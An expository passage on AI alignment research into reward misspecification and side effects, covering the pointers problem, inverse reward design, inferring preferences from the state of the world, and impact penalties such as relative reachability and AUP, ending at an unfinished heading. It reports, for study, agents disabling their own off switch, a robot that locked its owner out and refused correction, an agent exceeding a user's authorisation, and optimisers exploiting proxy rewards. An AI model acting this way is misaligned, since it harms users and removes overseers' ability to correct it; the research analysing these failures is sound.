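Even if the designer's words refer to the right things, the machine may have no counterpart for them. John Wentworth calls this the pointers problem. In *The Pointers Problem*, he represents a person as an agent who maximises expected utility within their own causal model of the world. Most of the model's variables are latent. People infer trees, cars and other people's feelings from light and sound instead of observing them directly.

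People care about the true values of these latent variables, not anyone's estimates of them. Someone may want a friend who disappeared ten years ago to be living happily, and never find out whether they are. The wish is about the friend's life, not the light that reaches the person's eyes. Nor is it about a complete physical description of the world, since people cared about one another long before they had heard of quantum fields.

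A latent variable may match nothing in the world. Wentworth gives the example of someone who wants ghosts to be happy, not just to believe that ghosts are happy. If there are no ghosts, no state of the world counts as success. The word "tree", by contrast, picks out a pattern that recurs in many places, so examining one tree helps predict what the next will be like. A machine with a very different model would therefore also have a reason to notice trees.

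Many things people care about are less clearly real than trees but more real than ghosts. Doctors use "depression" for a cluster of symptoms because the word helps them predict how a patient will feel and choose a treatment. A machine that predicted each symptom separately might have no variable for depression, so a designer who asked it to reduce depression would have to decide whether relieving the symptoms was enough.

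Wentworth describes a dilemma for any AI that tries to help a person. If the AI uses the person's model of the world, it inherits their mistakes, but a better model may lack the variables their values depend on. Asking the person to judge the AI's plans directly doesn't avoid this, because a plan may involve things their model doesn't include, just as the model of someone in the Middle Ages didn't include genetic engineering.

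The AI could instead show people pictures of possible worlds and learn from how they rank them. It might then learn that people rank worlds with unreported killings above worlds where mass graves appear in the news. This resembles the lamp by the thermometer, since the AI raises people's estimate of a world's value without raising the value itself. But Wentworth notes that this description assumes there is a real value from which the estimate departs. Saying what that value is requires solving the pointers problem first.

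### When a machine replaces its own model

The same difficulty can arise within one machine. In 2011, Peter de Blanc called this an ontological crisis. An agent has a utility function over the states of its model, then learns a better model with different states. The old function doesn't assign a utility to any of the new states.

De Blanc proposes translating the utility function from the agent's old model to its new one. He treats a model as a set of states, with probabilities for what the agent will observe in each state and for how its actions change the state. The agent looks for a probabilistic mapping between the new states and the old ones that makes the two models' predictions agree as closely as possible. Each new state then gets the average utility of the old states it maps to.

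Suppose that the heating controller's old model has two states, warm with a utility of 1 and cold with a utility of 0. The thermometer reads "high" 90 per cent of the time in a warm room and 10 per cent of the time in a cold one. The new model adds a third state, a draughty room, where the thermometer reads "high" half the time. Leave aside for a moment how the states respond to actions. An equal mixture of warm and cold predicts the same readings, since

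0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5,

so the draughty room gets a utility of 0.5. That seems a sensible answer for a state the designer never considered.

The new model might also include a cold room with the lamp on, where the thermometer reads "high" 90 per cent of the time. This state best matches "warm", so the cold room gets a utility of 1. If the controller can switch the lamp off, the match is worse, because doing so lowers the reading in this state but not in a warm room. The translation would then probably be a compromise between warm and cold, which still gives the cold room too much utility.

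The method preserves what the old states predicted about observations and actions. This may be all that an agent can recover from its old model, but the designer cared about the room. The method also finds a best match even when every match is poor. A utility function that values happy ghosts would become one that values whatever in the new model most resembles them, perhaps certain noises in old houses. A designer would want to know how much the two models' predictions still differ before letting the machine act on the new function.

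### How much of this gets in a designer's way

People handle changes of this kind without much trouble. In 1863 the chemist Alexis Damour found that the stones people called jade were two different minerals, and both kept the name. People still wanted warm rooms after physicists explained heat as the motion of molecules. Children learn to add large numbers from a few examples, and hardly any learn quus instead.

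Kripke's problem is also too general to guide a designer. It applies to "2 + 2" and to every instruction, so it can't show that one reward is riskier than another. People have built working pocket calculators despite it, so it isn't an obstacle to building machines that do what people ask.

Shared language may close much of the remaining gap. LaCroix (2022), in *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, argues that robust value alignment is impossible without it. The paper compares designers and machines to shareholders and a chief executive, who want different things and have different information. The more complicated the information they must share, the richer their means of communication must be, and LaCroix argues that only something like natural language is rich enough.

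Language models now meet much of this condition. If asked whether a lamp beside the thermometer would warm the room, a current model will very probably answer as the designer would. It has learned how people use words like "warm" from an enormous amount of human writing, which no table of test cases could replace. But LaCroix claims only that language is necessary. A model can correctly explain what the designer meant by h while its training rewards the thermometer's reading.

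The indeterminacy causes more trouble with a strong optimiser than in conversation. People talking rarely meet cases where two readings of a word differ, and when they do it is mostly by accident. An optimiser will seek out those cases if they score highest, as with the thin spike in Cross and colleagues' construction. Hardly any trip to an airport 30 kilometres away takes 4 hours and 16 minutes, but a car that searches widely enough will choose one that does if the clock resets at that point.

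This problem is more serious when the machine can reach more options, and less familiar ones. A car that can only pick one of three ordinary routes will never reset the clock, so its designer can ignore the difference between driving time and what the program computes. The designer of a more capable system can settle hard cases as they come up, as people do. For example, the passenger can say that stopping at the perimeter fence doesn't count as arriving. This works if somebody notices the case before it has done much harm and the machine accepts the correction. The household robot that locked its owner out did not accept correction.

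## Inferring what the author of an objective left unsaid

The passenger can correct the car each time it does something unwanted, but taxi drivers rarely need correcting. They treat "the airport, as fast as you can" as evidence of what the passenger wants, and combine it with what they know about passengers and roads. A machine could likewise treat an objective function as evidence of what somebody wanted in the particular situations they had in mind, rather than as the definition of what to maximise.

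### What a listener adds

The philosopher John Searle argued that the literal meaning of an instruction determines what counts as obeying it only given certain background assumptions, and that nobody could write all of these down. "Cut" means the same in "cut the grass" and "cut the cake", but someone who ran a lawnmower over the cake would not have obeyed.

The philosopher Paul Grice studied what speakers convey without saying it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example "some of the apples are red". Listeners usually conclude that not all of the apples are red, because a speaker who meant all of them would have said so.

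The same reasoning seems to give the wrong answer for the passenger, who wanted to arrive alive and could have said so, but didn't. The speaker who chose "some" was thinking about how many apples were red, while the passenger wasn't thinking about crashes. Leaving something out is good evidence of not caring about it only if the speaker had it in mind and didn't take it for granted. So a machine that interprets an objective needs information about which situations its author was considering.

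### Gaps in contracts

Judges often have to decide what a contract requires in situations the parties never considered. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The parties presumably didn't mean the buyer to pay for rotten peas, or the seller to deliver after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, though the agreement looks complete without these exceptions.

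Economists call a contract complete if it fixes the agent's reward for every action in every possible state of the world. A reward function always does this, even for cases its designer never thought about. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore compare gaps in contracts with misspecified rewards, and find mostly the same causes. People can't foresee every circumstance, and it costs money to work out terms for the ones they can foresee. Contracts leave out what a court couldn't verify, much as reward functions leave out what engineers don't yet know how to train. Contract writers and reward designers may also plan to revise their work later. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are routine and largely unavoidable.

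When a contract between people leaves something out, law and custom can supply an implied term. Suppose a customer pays a mover for each box carried across a room, and a vase later appears in the way. The contract does not mention vases, but the mover will walk around this one. A mover who ignores the implied term may have to pay for the vase, lose future work or feel ashamed. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes faces none of these penalties.

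Whether the implied term is to protect the vase depends on the context. If the boxes hold medical equipment that trauma patients urgently need, nobody cares about the vase, unless it is sacred and the patients believe that breaking it would anger the gods. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that programming in a community's norms would be as impossible as writing a complete contract. They want machines to predict, in each context, which actions a community would condemn, and to count that against those actions, much as people anticipate guilt. This requires learning patterns in a group's behaviour rather than one person's preferences. They propose this as a direction for research and do not give an algorithm. Seven years later, *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) still described the implications of incomplete contracting for language models as underexplored.

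Contract theory also includes advice on quantities that nobody manages to put into an objective. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that when an agent has both measurable and unmeasurable tasks, rewarding the measurable ones less strongly can be better. A school that pays teachers by test scores will get more test preparation and less creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may work better. Similarly, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a self-driving car may need a weak reward for speed if its reward for cooperating with other drivers is unreliable.

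### Inverse reward design

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the reward a designer writes down, the proxy, as evidence from which to calculate what the true reward is likely to be. They assume that designers tend to choose a proxy that leads to good behaviour, judged by the true reward, in the environment the designers have in mind. The choice is therefore not evidence of how the proxy would perform in other environments.

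A path has features φ, such as the number of grass cells it crosses. A reward function gives each feature a weight, and the path's score is the weighted sum w·φ. Let w̃ be the proxy's weights and w a candidate for the true weights. Let φ̃ be the average features of the paths that the robot takes in the training environment when it pursues the proxy. The probability that the designer chooses this proxy is

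P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β · w·φ̃),

where β measures how good the designer is at choosing. Bayes' rule then gives the robot's beliefs about the true weights:

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β · w·φ̃) / Z(w).

P(w) is the probability of w before the robot sees the proxy. Z(w) sums the same exponential over every proxy the designer could have chosen, so a candidate w doesn't become more probable just by giving every path a high score. As *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explains, the robot must already know what those proxies are and how it would behave under each.

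In the paper's main example, a designer expects a robot to cross only dirt and grass on its way to a target, and the robot later meets lava. Some illustrative numbers show how the inference works. Let a path's score be

−(steps) − g × (grass cells) + l × (lava cells),

where g is 0 or 1 and l is −10, 0 or 10. All six combinations are equally likely at first. The training map has two routes, one with six steps over dirt and one with four steps over grass. The designer can choose a proxy with g = 1, which sends the robot over the dirt, or one with g = 0, which sends it over the grass. Both have l = 0.

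The designer chooses g = 1. If grass matters, the dirt route is worth −6 and the grass route −8, so with β = 1 the probability of this choice is e⁻⁶/(e⁻⁶ + e⁻⁸), or 0.88. If grass doesn't matter, the routes are worth −6 and −4, and the probability is 0.12. The robot can therefore be 88 per cent sure that the designer wants it to avoid grass. But the training map has no lava, so l doesn't affect either probability, and its three values remain equally likely. *Deep Safety*, the Future of Life Institute's report on a 2017 conference, likewise says that a lava-avoiding reward is as likely as a lava-indifferent or lava-seeking one.

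The robot now meets a map with a four-step route that crosses one lava cell, and an eight-step route over dirt.

| True weight on lava | Short route over lava | Long route over dirt |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −14 | −8 |
| 0 | −4 | −8 |
| 10 | 6 | −8 |
| Average of the three | −4 | −8 |
| Worst of the three | −14 | −8 |

A robot that takes the proxy literally uses l = 0 and crosses the lava. A robot that maximises the average score also crosses it, because averaging the scores is the same as using the average weights, and the average of l is 0. The inference helps only if the robot also plans cautiously. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot choose the path with the highest worst-case score, which here is the long route.

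This kind of caution depends on the reference point used to measure the features. If we measured both routes' features relative to those of the short route, the same route would still be better for any given weights. But the short route would score 0 whatever the weight on lava, while the long route would score 6, −4 or −14. The cautious robot would choose the short route, because its worst case is 0 rather than −14, and walk into the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several reference points and found that the average features from training worked best. They attribute this to the similarity between their training and test maps, and expect the best reference point to vary with the situation.

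The robot also can't tell whether something unfamiliar is good or bad. If the cell contained a pot of gold instead of lava, all the numbers in the table would stay the same and the robot would avoid the gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be important.

### When lava is not among the features

In the worked example, the robot has a feature that counts lava cells but doesn't know the feature's weight. Without this feature, a lava cell counts only as another step. Every candidate reward then scores the short route −4 and the long route −8, and the robot crosses the lava without any uncertainty. Neither Bayes' rule nor cautious planning can help, because every reward the robot considers scores lava the same as dirt.

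The robot can avoid lava even without a feature labelled "lava". In a harder version of the experiment, the robot saw each cell as 50 numbers whose typical values depended on the terrain. The designer forgot about lava, took 1,000 samples of dirt, grass and target cells, and fitted a reward to their numbers. Many other rewards would have led to the same behaviour on familiar terrain but given lava very different scores. The robot considered these rewards too, so it planned routes that avoided most of the lava.

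The robot did worse when the designer first trained a classifier to label every cell as dirt, grass or target, and then based the reward on the labels. The classifier had no label for lava and sometimes labeled it a target. The robot can represent uncertainty about a missing quantity only if that quantity affects something it measures and some of the candidate rewards depend on that measurement. For example, a car that records only how long each trip takes can't represent uncertainty about whether injuries matter.

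### What the author expected to happen

Inverse reward design assumes that one true reward applies in both the designer's environment and the real one. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, argue that such a reward may not exist. In their example, a machine has two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one. The supervisor wants the safe state but is mistaken about which switch leads to it, so no reward can both seem right to the supervisor and make the agent press the correct switch.

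This works because the supervisor can reward only the pressing of switches. In the model, a reward is for taking an action in a state, and the agent can't act once it reaches either end state. A reward for being in the safe state would be right under both the supervisor's beliefs and the facts. Still, the problem does arise when people reward the steps they believe will lead to a result, as they often do.

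Mechergui and Sreedharan define misspecification by the outcomes that the author expected. An expectation limits how often the agent should be in a given set of states, for example that it should never be in a crash. A reward that seems adequate to its author is misspecified if some optimal policy for it in the real environment violates an expectation. The definition also covers cases where an author doesn't mention a state because they wrongly believe it is impossible.

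One algorithm covers expectations that the agent must visit a state or must never visit it. It assumes the agent knows how the objective's author believes the environment works. The agent calculates which policies would be optimal under those beliefs. The author might want it to avoid any state that none of these policies visit and to reach any state that they all visit. The agent looks for a plan that works in the actual environment and meets all these possible requirements. If it can't find one, it asks the author about particular states.

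Suppose the passenger wrongly believes the car can't go faster than 120 km/h. The fastest trip the passenger can imagine doesn't involve driving at 180, so the car treats 180 as possibly forbidden. It treats 60 as possibly forbidden too, and drives at 120, as the passenger expected. If roadworks make this impossible, it asks whether 60 is acceptable. But a passenger who knows the car can do 180, and hasn't thought about what "as fast as possible" would mean, isn't protected in this way. The best trip under that passenger's beliefs does involve driving at 180, so the algorithm concludes that the passenger doesn't object to it.

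Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the algorithm on five kinds of grid world with up to 144 cells. It asked between 1.4 and 14.3 questions on average, depending on the grid, and is guaranteed not to choose a plan that violates an expectation. A simplified version of inverse reward design violated between 0.9 and 6 expectations on average. That version skipped the Bayesian inference and couldn't ask questions, while the new algorithm got correct answers to all of its questions, so the comparison is better evidence for asking questions than against inverse reward design.

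### Evidence in an undisturbed room

People also leave evidence of their preferences without writing or saying anything. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, point out that a robot usually starts work somewhere people have already arranged to suit themselves. If a vase has survived in a busy room, someone probably took care not to break it. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) describes a similar case, in which a paved path and a carpet lead to the same place. If the carpet is pristine, people must have avoided it on purpose, and the robot should too.

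The algorithm of Shah and colleagues considers everything a person, Alice, might have done before the robot arrived. If θ stands for the weights of her reward function and s₀ for the state in which the robot finds the room, then

P(s₀ | θ) = Σ P(past | θ),

where the sum covers every past that ends in s₀. The robot looks for the θ that makes the present state most likely, while also taking its prior beliefs about θ into account. It assumes that Alice chose almost at random when her options were about equally good, and nearly always took the best one when the difference was large.

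Suppose Alice crossed the room five times, each time choosing between two equally short routes, one of which would have broken the vase. If she didn't care about the vase, it had a 1/2⁵ chance of surviving, or about 3 per cent. If she did care, the chance was close to 100 per cent. A robot that starts with even odds that she cares, and then sees the vase intact, should be 97 per cent sure that she does.

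Shah and colleagues tested this kind of inference in small grid worlds with hand-written features. A robot rewarded only for reaching a door went around a vase in its way. In another test, a toy train needed a new battery every ten steps. Alice, the robot's user, had started with two batteries. One was gone and the train was running, so the robot inferred that she wanted the train to keep running and put in the other battery, although its own reward covered only the door. A robot with no reward started picking apples after it saw two in a basket. Shah and colleagues are not sure this behavior is desirable, since a robot might carry out a task it has inferred instead of the one Alice gave it.

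The robot also has to combine the inferred reward with the one it was given. These often conflict, because the inferred reward usually favours leaving things as they are, while a task usually requires changing something. Shah and colleagues added the two together and tuned their relative weight by hand. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced the hand-written features with learned ones and trained models to simulate human actions backwards in time. The resulting agent could reproduce a specific skill in a physics simulator after seeing a single state from an expert's performance.

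The method failed when the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken. The vase would then have survived whether or not she cared about it, so its survival was no evidence that she did, and the robot broke it. A robot that didn't know where Alice had started left the vase alone, because it considered more possible routes, including some that passed the vase. The algorithm would also fail to infer that people want conditions they did nothing to bring about, such as oxygen in the atmosphere.

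Records of human behaviour have the same gap. A car might learn from thousands of trips to the airport in which nobody died or came close to dying. It would find no evidence that passengers want to survive, because survival never varied. It might also infer that drivers want to emit carbon dioxide, since every successful trip did so. Adding trips that people have marked as bad would correct the mistake about carbon dioxide, because those trips emitted it too. To learn that passengers want to survive, the car would need data from trips where safety was at stake, or people's answers to questions about hypothetical ones.

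### Telling preferences from mistakes

Even with unlimited data, the same behavior can fit different preferences. Someone who always leaves home late and then speeds to the airport may enjoy speeding, or may want a calm trip and keep underestimating how long it takes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask whether a machine could ever tell which is true by watching that person.

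They describe a person as a reward function R and a planner p. The planner includes all of the person's reasoning, biases and errors, and turns the reward into behaviour π, so that p(R) = π. They prove that for any reward function and any behaviour, some planner connects the two. The proof is short, since one such planner ignores the reward and always produces that behaviour. Here are four ways to explain the late driver:

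| Reward | Planner |
|---|---|
| a calm trip and arriving on time | sensible, but underestimates driving times |
| 1 for whatever the driver actually does, 0 for anything else | always takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| −1 for whatever the driver actually does, 0 for anything else | always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |
| 0 for everything | does the same things whatever the reward |

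All four explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation, so watching the driver for longer can't separate them. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do in such cases, doesn't work here either. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any explanation must reproduce the behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than a description of the behaviour. The last three are hardly longer than such a description, while the sensible one also has to separate the driver's wishes from the driver's errors. Reversing both parts of the sensible explanation gives another of about the same length, in which the driver hates calm trips and plans to get the opposite of what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann call these results semi-formal because they depend on using a "reasonable"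 programming language.

As with the rule-following problem, people manage well enough in practice, and they often agree about when somebody has made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as a sign that people share "normative assumptions", their term for assumptions about what people want or how they go wrong that nobody could deduce from behaviour alone. They conclude that designers must build some of these into the machine.

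The methods above already make such assumptions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the proxy works well in the training environment. Shah and colleagues assume that Alice mostly got what she wanted. If she had reliably done the opposite of what she wanted, the pristine carpet would show that she loved walking on it. Mechergui and Sreedharan assume that the agent knows the person's beliefs about the environment. So the theorem doesn't refute these methods, but each depends on its assumption being right, and more observations of the same behaviour may not reveal that it's wrong.

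### Objectives in ordinary language

A designer could also state the objective in words instead of as a formula, since language models have learned many of the assumptions that people leave unstated. Su, Sun and Yu (2026) argue in *The End of Reward Engineering* that language models are making hand-written rewards obsolete for groups of cooperating agents. They write that "language preserves intent", since an instruction such as "collaborate efficiently" covers smooth handoffs and graceful recovery from failures, which a weighted sum of task completion and collisions would miss.

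Their main evidence is EUREKA, a system in which the language model GPT-4 is given a description of a task and the code of its environment, then writes and refines a reward function. Its rewards did better than those of human experts on 83 per cent of 29 simulated robot tasks. This is good evidence that a model can write a reward that gets a task done, but it doesn't show what happens to quantities outside the task. EUREKA also produces an ordinary reward function with a fixed set of terms, so anything the model inferred from the description but left out of the code has no effect on the robot's reward.

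This objection is weaker against another proposal by Su and colleagues, in which language models control the agents directly and can reread the instruction in each new situation. But Su and colleagues concede that "agents should cooperate" could mean sharing resources, keeping out of each other's way or actively helping, and that different models may interpret it differently. They propose experiments to test their claims but do not report any.

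Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, measured how well models write down what they can recognise. In one test, models saw a list of 15 words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter". They either judged the words one at a time or wrote out all the words that fitted the rule. The score, called F1, is

2 × (correct words listed) / (words listed + words that fit).

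A model that lists three of six fitting words, and no wrong ones, scores 6/9, or 0.67. From the smallest model in the main series (3 billion parameters) to the largest (72 billion), the score for judging rose from 0.60 to 0.77, and the score for listing rose from 0.26 to 0.48. When Chen and colleagues asked the models for a program that applied the rule, the programs scored about 0.99, so the errors did not come from misunderstanding the rule.

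The gap was also large for computer code. Models that scored 0.74 to 0.90 at judging whether a program was correct wrote test suites that accepted only 19 to 42 per cent of correct programs. Their tests often enforced requirements that were not in the specification.

Omissions are hard to catch afterwards. Models that reviewed answer keys found wrongly included answers six to seven times as often as missing ones. A reviewer can challenge a listed answer, but has to work out the whole list again to notice a missing one. In 43,227 scored items from a deployed system, missing answers outnumbered wrongly included ones by ten to one, although that count relies on a judge's verdicts rather than a known list of correct answers.

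Leaving acceptable answers out of a key makes it too strict, whereas the passenger made the car's objective too permissive by leaving out safety. The main results also come from models that answered without reasoning first. When OpenAI's GPT-5.1 could reason, its gap on the word rules shrank from 0.259 to 0.008. Reasoning helped less with test suites, where the gap for Anthropic's Opus fell from 0.274 to 0.096 and GPT-5.1 did not improve.

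The study nevertheless weakens the case for having a model turn an instruction into a reward function. A model might reject a plan that breaks a vase, but leave vases out of the reward function it writes. If so, a designer would do better to have the model judge particular plans as they come up. But an optimiser that searches for plans the model approves of can over-optimise that approval, as it can any learned reward.

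*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that benchmarks for language-model agents usually count a run as successful if the agent completes the request, even if it also makes changes that nobody asked for. The paper introduces a benchmark, SABENCH, that separates reaching the goal from staying within what the user authorised. For example, an agent that cancels a flight as requested and also cancels the hotel has reached the goal but exceeded its authority.

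Some earlier benchmarks check for part of this. τ-bench, for example, compares the final state of a database with the expected one. Unlike a list of prohibitions, this comparison can catch changes that nobody thought to forbid. But it covers only what the database records, and somebody still has to decide which extra changes the user would have welcomed.

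## Protecting unlisted quantities by default penalties and limited optimisation

τ-bench compares a database with its expected final state, using the default that whatever the request didn't mention should stay as it was. People use a similar default to predict what actions do. For example, if they hear that a robot switched on a lamp, they assume the walls stayed the same colour. An objective function has no such default, so the car's objective −T doesn't reward leaving the rest of the world alone.

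### The frame problem

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes found that they needed a default in 1969, when they tried to describe actions in formal logic. To prove that one person could telephone another, they had to assume that someone who owns a telephone still owns it after looking up a number. They might need one such statement for every combination of action and fact, or 100,000 for a hundred kinds of action and a thousand facts. The need for so many statements is called the frame problem. STRIPS, a planning program from 1971, avoided most of these statements by listing only the facts that each action changes and assuming by default that all the others stay the same.

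That default improves predictions but doesn't affect preferences. A planner that uses it can correctly predict that pushing a box through a vase will break the vase, and still choose to push it if its goal concerns only the box. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) relate side effects to the frame problem and try to give objectives a default too.

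Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni made an early attempt in 1994. They imagined a software agent that has to bring disk use below 90 per cent and does so by deleting irreplaceable files. They proposed that users state "don't-disturb" conditions alongside the goal. If the condition is that a file is backed up on tape, every file backed up at the start must stay backed up throughout the plan. The planner rejects or repairs any plan that breaks the condition. This protects quantities that the goal omits, but only if the user lists them in the conditions, and someone who forgot to mention vases in the goal may forget them there too.

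### A baseline, a deviation and a weight

An impact penalty is meant to protect things that nobody listed. In the form that Krakovna and colleagues use, the agent's reward at each step is

r(s, a) − β · d(s′; b).

The first term is the ordinary reward for taking action a in state s. The second is the penalty, which is a weight β times the deviation of the resulting state s′ from a baseline state b, as measured by d.

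The penalty's weight has to be high enough to deter avoidable side effects but low enough to allow changes that the task needs. A robot can easily walk round a vase, but it can't make an omelette without breaking eggs. Suppose that either task gives a reward of 50 and that walking round the vase reduces the reward by 2. Breaking the vase counts as a deviation of 0.5, and breaking three eggs counts as 0.875. The robot will then walk round the vase if the weight is above 4, and it will still make the omelette if the weight is below about 57. A strict ban on irreversible changes would rule out the omelette however much somebody wanted it.

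### A vase under two baselines

The choice of baseline can make a penalty cause the damage it was meant to prevent. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' grid worlds, a conveyor belt carries a vase towards an edge, where it will fall and break. The robot gets a reward of 50 for taking the vase off the belt.

Suppose β = 1 and the deviation is 1 when the vase's condition differs from its baseline condition and 0 otherwise. Without the robot, the vase would break at step 3. If the robot rescues it and later puts it back, it breaks at step 8.

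One possible baseline is inaction, the state the world would be in if the robot had done nothing since the start. In that state the vase is broken from step 3 onwards, so the robot is penalised at every step when the vase is still whole. It does better by collecting the reward and then putting the vase back on the belt, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting.

The stepwise inaction baseline instead compares the robot's latest action with doing nothing at that step. To include delayed effects, it projects both cases forward, assuming the robot then stays idle. Rescuing the vase changes its future from broken to whole, which incurs a single penalty of 1. Putting it back changes its future again and adds another penalty of 1.

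| What the robot does | Total with inaction baseline | Total with stepwise inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Rescues the vase and leaves it | 50 − 18 = 32 | 50 − 1 = 49 |
| Rescues the vase, then puts it back | 50 − 5 = 45 | 50 − 2 = 48 |

A designer could also use the starting state as the baseline. This works for the vase, which starts out whole, but it fails when other people change things. In another grid world, the belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so a robot that must keep the starting state reachable takes the dish away before the customer can eat.

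The stepwise baseline has a different weakness. If a car on a winding road does nothing, it crashes and any coffee in it spills, so the penalty gives the car no reason to avoid spilling the coffee. Krakovna and colleagues suggest a better default, such as following the road, but find it hard to define one that doesn't depend on the task.

### Measuring what a change takes away

The illustration defined deviation in terms of a vase, but a general penalty needs a measure that doesn't mention vases. One candidate is how hard it is to return to the baseline state. But every irreversible action then gets the maximum penalty, so a robot that has broken one vase gets no further penalty for breaking more.

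Krakovna and colleagues therefore measure how many other states the agent can still reach. Let N be the number of steps it takes to get from state x to state y. The reachability of y from x is

R(x; y) = max E[γᴺ],

where the maximum is over policies and γ, at most 1, discounts states that take longer to reach. With γ = 1, this is the highest probability of ever reaching y. Relative reachability is the average loss compared with the baseline, over all states y in the set S:

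d(s′; b) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(b; y) − R(s′; y), 0).

Suppose a room contains several vases and the robot can break them but not mend them. When all of them are whole, the robot can bring about every combination of whole and broken vases. Breaking one vase rules out half of the combinations, for a deviation of 0.5. Breaking three vases, or three eggs, gives 0.875, and breaking k gives 1 − 1/2ᵏ. The penalty grows more slowly with each break. Once ten vases are broken, breaking another ninety adds less than 0.001 to the deviation. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting some states more than others, perhaps using human feedback, which could correct this.

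Alexander Turner and two co-authors generalised the idea in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019). Their method, AUP, measures how well the agent could still achieve other goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, and Qᵢ(s, a) is the highest discounted total that the agent could earn under the i-th of them after taking action a. With a₀ as the action of doing nothing, the agent maximises

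R(s, a) − λ · Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, a₀)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, a₀).

An agent that does nothing might still be able to attain totals of 10, 8 and 6 on three auxiliary goals. If breaking a vase reduces only the last total, to 0, the penalty is λ × 6/24, or λ/4.

Unlike relative reachability, this formula also penalises gains in ability. This matters when an agent can disable its own off switch, because doing so increases what the agent can reach, and a penalty on losses alone doesn't discourage it. When Krakovna and colleagues tested this with the inaction baseline, agents disabled the switch when penalised only for losses, but not when penalised for all changes. However, penalising gains can also discourage useful changes. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025), which adopts the stepwise baseline, penalises only changes for the worse.

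### Results in grid worlds and with language models

Krakovna and colleagues trained agents with each combination of baseline and measure, averaging over 20 runs. They scaled the scores so that 1 means the behaviour the designer wanted and 0 means the behaviour the test was meant to expose. In the box test, the shortest path to the goal pushes a box into a corner, where the agent can't get it out. The table gives the results for discounted relative reachability.

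| Test | No penalty | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | 0.8 | 0 | near 1 | near 1 |
| Vase on a belt | 0.98 | near 1 | 0 | near 1 |
| Box | 0 | near 1 | near 1 | near 1 |

AUP's deviation measure also did well on all three tests with the stepwise baseline. The measure based only on returning to the baseline state scored 0 on the box test with every baseline.

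Only the box test shows a penalty preventing a side effect. In the other two, an agent with no penalty already did nearly as well as possible, and those tests measure whether the penalty introduces new harm. Krakovna and colleagues chose the penalty weight β separately for each test and penalty, trying values from 0.1 to 300 and keeping the one that scored best by the designer's true preferences. A designer who could compute that score in a real task could use it as the reward. The experiments therefore show that a suitable weight exists in these small worlds, but not how to find one without knowing those preferences.

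Computing how reachable each state is from every other is impractical in environments much larger than a grid world. Turner and other co-authors later tried AUP in SafeLife, a set of larger games based on Conway's Game of Life, where an agent's actions can set off changes across a pattern of cells. With a single randomly generated auxiliary reward, the agent completed its tasks and avoided many side effects, with a modest loss in performance.

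Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt the penalty to language models and adjust the weight during use. They replace the auxiliary rewards with scores from several overseers, which can be smaller language models. The agent chooses the action with the highest value of its own score minus λ times the penalty

Δ(s, a) = Σ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|,

where qᵢ is the score from the i-th overseer and a₀ is a cautious fallback action. After each step, the weight λ rises by η(ℓ − α), where ℓ is the harm observed, α is the rate of harm that the designer will accept and η sets the speed of adjustment. With η = 0.1 and α = 0.1, a violation raises λ by 0.09 and a clean step lowers it by 0.01. The weight therefore stays level when one step in ten is a violation.

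A test of this approach used text adventures from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that labels ethical violations such as stealing and deception. In one game, an agent with no penalty had a violation rate of 21.5 per cent and earned an average reward of 54.0. With a target of 15 per cent, the rate fell to 12.7 per cent and the reward was 55.5. A target of 5 per cent lowered the rate to 6.2 per cent but also lowered the reward to 39.5. An agent that always took the fallback action earned 35.0.

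This method chooses β by observing violations, so a person or a system has to recognise them. In the experiment, a language model counted violations using the benchmark's categories, and the five overseers specialised in harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust respectively. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that controlling an average rate is less suitable for very rare catastrophes, since the weight rises only after something has gone wrong.

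Other recent experiments show that penalties can interfere with the task. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), language-model agents do one another favours, some of which can harm an absent team. Penalising harmful favours cut the rate of harm among favours that carried this risk from 43.9 to 24.1 per cent, but it also reduced the share of favours granted from 77.5 to 70.5 per cent. *RLVP* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which training on a penalty with no reward for the outcome reduced task success to zero in every run, because doing nothing useful avoided every penalty.

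### Whether a penalty can avoid naming things

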